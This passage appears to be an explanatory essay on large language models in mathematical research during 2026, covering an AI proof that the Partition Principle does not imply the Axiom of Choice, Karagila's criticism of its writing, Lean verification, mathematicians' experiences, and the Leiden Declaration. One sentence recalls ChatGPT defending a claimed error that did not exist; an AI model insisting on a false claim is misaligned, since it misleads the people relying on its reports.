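The Axiom of Choice guarantees that any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one element from each set. This is obvious for a finite collection, but the axiom also covers infinite collections, even when there is no rule for making the picks.

Under the Partition Principle, a set divided into non-empty pieces that do not overlap has at least as many elements as pieces. Set theorists express this using functions between the original set, A, and the set of pieces, B. If some function from A to B takes every value in B (a surjection), then some function from B to A never takes the same value twice (an injection).

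Without the Axiom of Choice, a set can sometimes be divided into more pieces than it has elements, though this seems obviously impossible. For example, suppose two real numbers belong to the same piece when their difference is a rational number. In some mathematical universes where the Axiom of Choice fails, this divides the number line into more pieces than it has points.

The Axiom of Choice implies the Partition Principle in two lines:

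1. Let f be a surjection from A to B. For each b in B, some elements of A have the value b under f, so choose one of them and call it g(b).
2. If g(b) = g(c), then b = f(g(b)) = f(g(c)) = c, so g is an injection from B to A.

The converse is much harder because the Partition Principle guarantees only that some injection from B to A exists. The function g picks an element from each of the pieces that f defines, but this injection may send a piece to an element of a different piece. *Iterating PP-packages without Choice* (Gilson, 2026) reports that Bertrand Russell nevertheless conjectured in 1906 that the two principles were equivalent, and announces a proof that they are not.

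To refute Russell, one has to build a universe that satisfies the other axioms of set theory and the Partition Principle but not the Axiom of Choice. This is difficult because the Partition Principle already implies a good deal of choice. For instance, Gilson (2025) explains in *Partition Principle without Choice via Symmetric Iterations and Sheaf–Toposes* that it lets one choose an element from each set in any well-ordered family of nonempty sets. So choice has to fail for some family that cannot be well-ordered.

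Set theorists usually make the Axiom of Choice fail by adding new objects to a universe and then keeping only the sets that are symmetric with respect to those objects. This removes the functions needed to make the choices. It can easily also remove injections that the Partition Principle requires, and the principle has to hold for every set in the universe, not just the new ones. Restoring the missing injections can create new sets that lack required injections, or restore the full Axiom of Choice.

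OpenAI's model proved that such a universe is possible, so the Partition Principle does not imply the Axiom of Choice. Unlike the unit distance result, this was the answer at least one leading specialist had hoped for. After describing how a 2020 attempt by other researchers had failed, Karagila had written that he would keep trying to prove this by more traditional methods. The model therefore found a proof that experts had looked for and not found, and it did so in set theory, the field in which Hamkins had got garbage from AI.

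### A checked proof that a specialist could not follow

Asaf Karagila, the set theorist who in January had watched ChatGPT defend its claim of an error that did not exist, had offered a bottle of whisky for a solution to the problem. Two days after the release, he announced in *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics* (Karagila, 2026) that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would not get the bottle.

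He objected to the writing. He had looked at the paper only briefly, but he can normally skim a paper on the Axiom of Choice and see what its authors did or meant to do. He could not do that with this one. He called it "unclear, muddled", with slightly wrong terminology and strangely stated theorems, and he singled out Lemmas 7.4 and 8.1 as things one would not expect in such a paper. The references were also odd. The paper cited his work on an advanced construction, the Bristol model, for a basic introduction to symmetric extensions, and it relied on at least three sets of unpublished lecture notes. One of these was his own, cited for a proposition he was certain had appeared in published papers. He thought a journal should reject such a paper without sending it to referees.

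Karagila did not identify a mathematical error. He had not read the Lean code, because he knows little about Lean and the code was enormous. In a second post, on why he does not trust Lean code written by AI, he acknowledged that some readers thought this disqualified his criticism. But a Lean proof does not address most of his complaints, because it can establish that a theorem is true without showing a set theorist why it is true or providing a technique for the next problem. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, drew the same distinction in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results verified in Lean, but he regards this as an appeal to authority until he has studied the proof himself.

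Buzzard found in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that, of the 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean had not checked it. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard had no reason to expect the remaining checks to fail. The three papers that OpenAI later retracted, because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

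The statement needs particular care because Lean's own logic includes a form of the Axiom of Choice, so it cannot be proved directly in Lean that the Partition Principle holds and choice fails. The formal statement has to define the axioms of set theory within Lean and then make a claim about what those axioms can and cannot prove. Anyone who checks it has to know both Lean and set theory.

Karagila's complaint is almost the reverse of Hamkins's. Hamkins was afraid of text that reads like a proof but is wrong, whereas here the theorem is right but an expert on exactly this subject could not read the paper as a proof. The two failures affect a working set theorist in a similar way, since somebody has to spend days working out what the document says. Karagila compared the whole release to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a website with more requests than it can handle. In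 *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) were equally worried about the limited supply of human attention. OpenAI has promised better citations and exposition in future releases.

### Hamkins's claims after these results

The 2026 results count most clearly against Hamkins's guess about where the ideas in AI success stories generally come from. The unit distance proof is an important success, and nobody had given the model its central idea. The guess may still be right about many other cases. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October results, as Leech and colleagues noted, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

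Hamkins's complaint about reliability is weaker than it was. It accurately described the products of late 2025, and First Proof's February trials support it. By October, a commercially available model was getting most research lemmas right, but its work still needed checking. The complaint does not apply where a complete Lean proof exists, an exception Hamkins made from the start.

None of these theorems shows whether the systems Hamkins paid for in 2025 helped him. His doubt about insight also remains, but it is now harder to say what he is doubting. After the unit distance result, four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how slowly the sums and products of a set of numbers can grow. People had learned something from what the model wrote, so a text generator has produced insight in the sense of an idea that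 other mathematicians can use. A correct proof is not evidence either way about whether the generator grasps the concepts behind the words.

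## What mathematicians still disagree about at the end of 2026

Hamkins does not appear to have commented publicly on AI since the podcast, so it is unclear whether he has changed his mind. Other mathematicians have largely stopped arguing about whether LLMs can do mathematics. Hugo Duminil-Copin, a Fields medallist at the University of Geneva, is a critic of how companies use AI, but in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) he called its progress "spectacular" and wrote that the best models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks. Mathematicians now disagree about how much LLMs help in ordinary research and how their success may harm the subject.

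### How much LLMs help in daily research

Aaron Pixton, the algebraic geometer who assessed LLMs in August 2025, reassessed them a year later. He now uses them fairly often but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%.

| Task | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code to test examples | Helpful | Helpful; he checks the results only as much as he would check his own |
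| Finding papers | Helpful | Helpful as a starting point; he still follows up citations himself |
| LaTeX | Helpful | Helpful, including for diagrams and slides |
| Reading papers | Unhelpful | Still unhelpful; he considers LLM summaries dangerous |
| Learning mathematics | Unhelpful | Slightly helpful, mostly for checking his own ideas |
| Coming up with proofs | Unhelpful | Rarely helpful, though an attempt may contain a useful remark |

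The gain is small because the tools mostly speed up chores that never took much of his time. If those chores made up 13% of his working time, a tool that did them all instantly would make him only about 15% faster (1/0.87 ≈ 1.15). The rest of his work depends on how well he understands the mathematics, and he gets that understanding mainly from hours of thinking and talking to colleagues.

The main change since 2025 is in what Pixton calls sanity checking. He describes to a model a statement he has run into and asks whether it has an easy proof or counterexample. Earlier in the year, for instance, he had forgotten the standard argument that any convex polytope can be cut into simplices (the higher-dimensional versions of triangles) without adding new corners. A serious answer can take up to three hours, so he tends to ask just before taking a break. He can usually see at a glance whether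 the answer contains something useful. Sometimes writing out the question shows him the answer before he sends it.

LLMs still write long proofs badly. Pixton asked one to prove a statement by a method he suggested, and it returned a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation that he had missed. The other three relied on very believable lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair them, partly by asking the model to fix its own arguments, when he would have done better to take the observation and ignore the rest. He eventually gave up and found a better argument himself.

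Pixton's experience is close to what Hamkins described, though Pixton knows the tools well and admires the unit distance result. He thinks the famous successes hide a low success rate on hard problems. Many of his own questions are also open-ended, such as finding a good formula for some quantity, and he has noticed that LLMs have more trouble with these than with statements to prove or disprove. But he gave this personal estimate in August, before the third round of First Proof, and he expects other people's experience to differ widely.

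Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, finds LLMs more useful than Hamkins does. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says he asks them for references, explanations, code, counterexamples and proofs, among other things. He sees no good reason to let a machine prove "Lemma 3.2" but not "Theorem A". LLMs have also helped him start on years of notes about ideas he had put aside.

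He supervises the models closely. When one produces a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find the mistake, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat agreement between the models as proof that the argument is correct, because their errors are not independent. Suppose each of three models misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time. If they miss it independently, all three will miss it in 0.8% of cases (0.2³). If they always miss the same errors, all three will miss it in 20% of cases, the same rate as a single model.

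Idrissi is willing to check an LLM's proof of a result he wants. Pixton often isn't, because many of his queries are about narrow side questions, where a long proof may not be worth reading even if it is correct. So two careful users can agree that LLM proofs need checking but disagree about whether to ask for them.

### Which problems LLMs are good at

In August, a few days after OpenAI announced its ten results, Tim Gowers noticed that LLMs had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding an example or counterexample, as with the unit distance conjecture and the non-sofic group. The later results on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Partition Principle also fit this pattern.

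Gowers rejects the obvious explanation, that LLMs have a special talent for finding objects as opposed to proving general statements, partly because the distinction is less clear than it looks. Vinogradov's theorem states that there is a number N such that every odd number above N is a sum of three primes. Despite the words "there is", nobody would call this a result about finding a particular object, because all the difficulty lies in finding the primes for an arbitrary large odd number. Proofs of general statements also require a lot of finding. For example, someone using induction may need to find a stronger statement that is easier to carry from one step to the next. A talent for finding things should therefore produce great theorems too.

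People call a result a "counterexample" when they had reason to believe the opposite, so the category is not purely mathematical. Gowers had once worked on the Ramsey problem that OpenAI's model solved, and he had been trying to prove what turned out to be the right answer. He saw the result as an example of something he weakly expected, while others saw it as a counterexample.

Hamkins also doubted that LLMs had overtaken people at every part of mathematics, arguing that they work so fast that they would then have produced far more results. This argument has looked weaker since OpenAI's mass release in October, though the model behind it still failed on most of the problems it attempted.

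Gowers's explanation is that LLMs know a vast amount of mathematics and can keep trying after many failures. Finding a proof is like searching a tree in which each step offers several possible moves. If there are ten plausible moves at each of ten steps, there are ten billion routes. A mathematician who can reliably discard all but two moves at each step has only 1,024. Gowers calls this ability a "nose" for progress, and he suspects that people still have more of it than LLMs.

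This would explain AI's successes in finding examples, because some ways of finding an example need little judgement, such as going through a stock of standard objects, or choosing an object at random and showing that it probably works. Another method is to begin the proof without choosing the object, and add a requirement for it whenever a difficulty arises. This takes a sense of whether the requirements are leading towards a suitable object.

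The evidence for his explanation is suggestive at best. Experts who studied the AI solutions often reported that the approach was less novel than they had first thought, and that a suitable person could have found it with the right small hint. When Gowers discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, its answers often ended with the claim that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reductions sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had brought no visible progress. He thinks training may be part of the reason, because published proofs leave out the dead ends from which a reader could learn which directions are fruitful.

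An experiment would be hard to design, since an idea that looks like the product of deep thought may come from a paper in the training data. Gowers would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used a method he had never thought of trying and quickly led to much further work. He expects LLMs to produce such proofs, probably quite soon. Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at UCLA, thinks the systems he has worked with are already producing "beautiful new ideas" that go well beyond quick versions of familiar arguments.

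Gowers's doubt resembles Hamkins's doubt about insight but is easier to test. Gowers predicts that people will keep an advantage longest on problems that require a deep, heavily branching search, and results over the next few years can show whether he is right.

### Whether a correct proof is enough

The philosophers Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, raise an objection that better models would not remove. They argue that LLM proofs cannot give properly mathematical justification even if they are reliable, and they deny that LLMs are a neutral tool that mathematicians can use while carrying on as before. Hamkins's complaint, by contrast, was that the text looks like a proof and is often wrong, so it would lose its force if the text were almost always right.

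If an LLM's proofs were correct 999 times out of 1,000, its producing a proof of a theorem would be excellent evidence that the theorem is true. But this would be the same kind of evidence that a good weather forecast provides, whereas a mathematical proof is supposed to give reasons that a reader can follow to the conclusion.

Formal checking deals with part of this objection, because the LLM's track record no longer matters once Lean has accepted a proof of the right statement. But a person who knows only that Lean accepted the proof is still relying on something other than the argument, as Benjamin Friedman said of his own belief in such results. If a mathematician instead reads an LLM's proof and follows every step, it is hard to see what justification is missing, because the steps support the theorem whoever wrote them. The objection is therefore most convincing for proofs that nobody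 has understood, which became much more common in October.

Many working mathematicians also care about understanding, but for a more practical reason. On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists, including Duminil-Copin, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that LLMs can solve major problems in many fields, but object that AI companies treat those problems as benchmarks, while for mathematicians a solution is "a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it almost always took new ideas, which others then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. Companies often rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work, so the medallists fear that many ideas will never become part of what mathematicians know.

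Tao (2026) had given a reason for this mismatch on Mastodon in June. He wrote that mathematicians had told the public about only a few of their goals, such as solving open problems, and had passed on the rest informally from adviser to student. This did little harm while mathematicians ran the subject themselves, but a powerful AI system can pursue the stated goals in ways that undermine the unstated ones.

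By September, Tao was also worried that people were mining good open problems "in a non-renewable fashion" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Even a rumour that someone was working on a problem could set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, so mathematicians might stop sharing promising ideas. In January, commenters had cited Tao as the expert who liked the AI tools. He still thought they could speed up real mathematical study, but he had become one of the most prominent critics of how companies were using them.

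András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, answered arguments of this sort in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) without naming anyone. He admits he too fears for his job, but he thinks his colleagues often confuse that fear with the purpose of research. In his view, research should aim to enlarge public mathematical knowledge and understanding, whether people, AI or both make the discoveries. He wants to preserve the human ability to understand mathematics, but he would not keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working.

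Juhász and the medallists both value understanding, so their disagreement is largely about whether fast solutions damage it. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mathematicians learned from the unit distance proof, but Karagila could not follow the paper on the Partition Principle. The quality of the writing and whether anyone explains the result may matter more than how quickly a model found it.

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers comes close to Juhász's view. He would be sad to lose the pleasure of struggling with a problem for years, but he can't see why everyone should do mathematics the slow way just because a tiny fraction of the population enjoys it. He worries more about the loss of mathematical culture. If a pandemic killed every mathematician, the papers would survive, but reviving the subject from them would take decades. He thinks AI could have a similar but gentler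 effect if people no longer see a reason to spend years becoming experts.

To prevent this, Gowers would give most of the credit for a solution to the person who works out how to explain it, rather than to someone who obtained it from an LLM with a single prompt. One weakness he sees is that a future LLM may also be better at explaining. Daniel Litt, who is relatively enthusiastic about AI, also thinks academic institutions have to change. In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), he warned that human understanding could stall even with superhuman AI, and plausibly will if academic mathematics does not adapt.

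In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), a guest post on Tao's blog, Sahai gives a reason for people to do this work even then. He imagines an AI system designing a huge fusion power plant on principles that no person had thought of. Even a proved safety guarantee would apply only to a mathematical model of the plant, so someone would have to judge whether the model fits the real machine. AI might do that too, but then people would be making major decisions for reasons that no human community understands. Sahai therefore wants many more mathematicians, working in groups that might spend a year on one set of AI ideas. This is a good argument for understanding results that affect public safety. It gives much less reason to pay people to study results like the unit distance counterexample, unless such study is how they learn to handle the dangerous cases.

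### What the Leiden Declaration asks for, and who signed it

In September 2025 about 60 people met at Leiden University to discuss machines and mathematical research. A working group from the meeting published the Leiden Declaration (2026) on 2 June, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. By 24 November the declaration had 4,445 signatories.

The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, look for and cite the human work behind an AI result, and take full responsibility for errors. It does not ask them to give up AI, but it says that credit should go only to people. It calls on mathematical societies to insist on peer review and to oppose the use of papers as training data without consent. It also calls on governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing facilities, and on companies to meet the standards that mathematicians expect of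 one another.

The first threat on its list is almost exactly Hamkins's complaint, that AI can produce plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs. Gowers replied in July that this had become less of a problem since the Leiden meeting. He said that the best LLMs made things up much less often, and that he had just used Aristotle to put a complicated paper into Lean without needing to know Lean.

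He attended the meeting and was very glad the declaration existed, but he did not sign it. He was unsure about several of its more confident recommendations, including the one on credit. No person has received credit for solving the unit distance problem, and he thinks no person should. He also questioned the demand for consent, because mathematicians are usually delighted when other people train themselves on their papers.

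Tao appears to have signed the Leiden Declaration. He gave feedback on an early draft but was not in the working group. Michael Harris, a co-author of the declaration, named him as one of its supporters in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026). A Hacker News discussion, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, quotes the comment attached to his signature, which includes "I wholeheartedly endorse". Tao also presented the declaration in his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians on 24 July, according to its *News* page.

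Signing the Leiden Declaration doesn't show whether someone uses AI. Its *Signatories* page lists Scott Aaronson, who had used GPT-5 in his own research. Karagila, who generally avoids AI for mathematics, also signed, as did the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, Scholze compared mathematical ideas to children. He does not want AI to educate his children, and he likewise develops his ideas without it.

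Gowers, who has a reputation for celebrating AI results, has mixed feelings about them. Twice, younger collaborators gave GPT-5.6 Pro a problem he loved and had thought hard about, and it solved the problem at the first attempt. He found this strange and not particularly pleasant, but he was quite pleased to see the problems solved. He had felt much the same many times before, when another mathematician solved a problem he was fond of.
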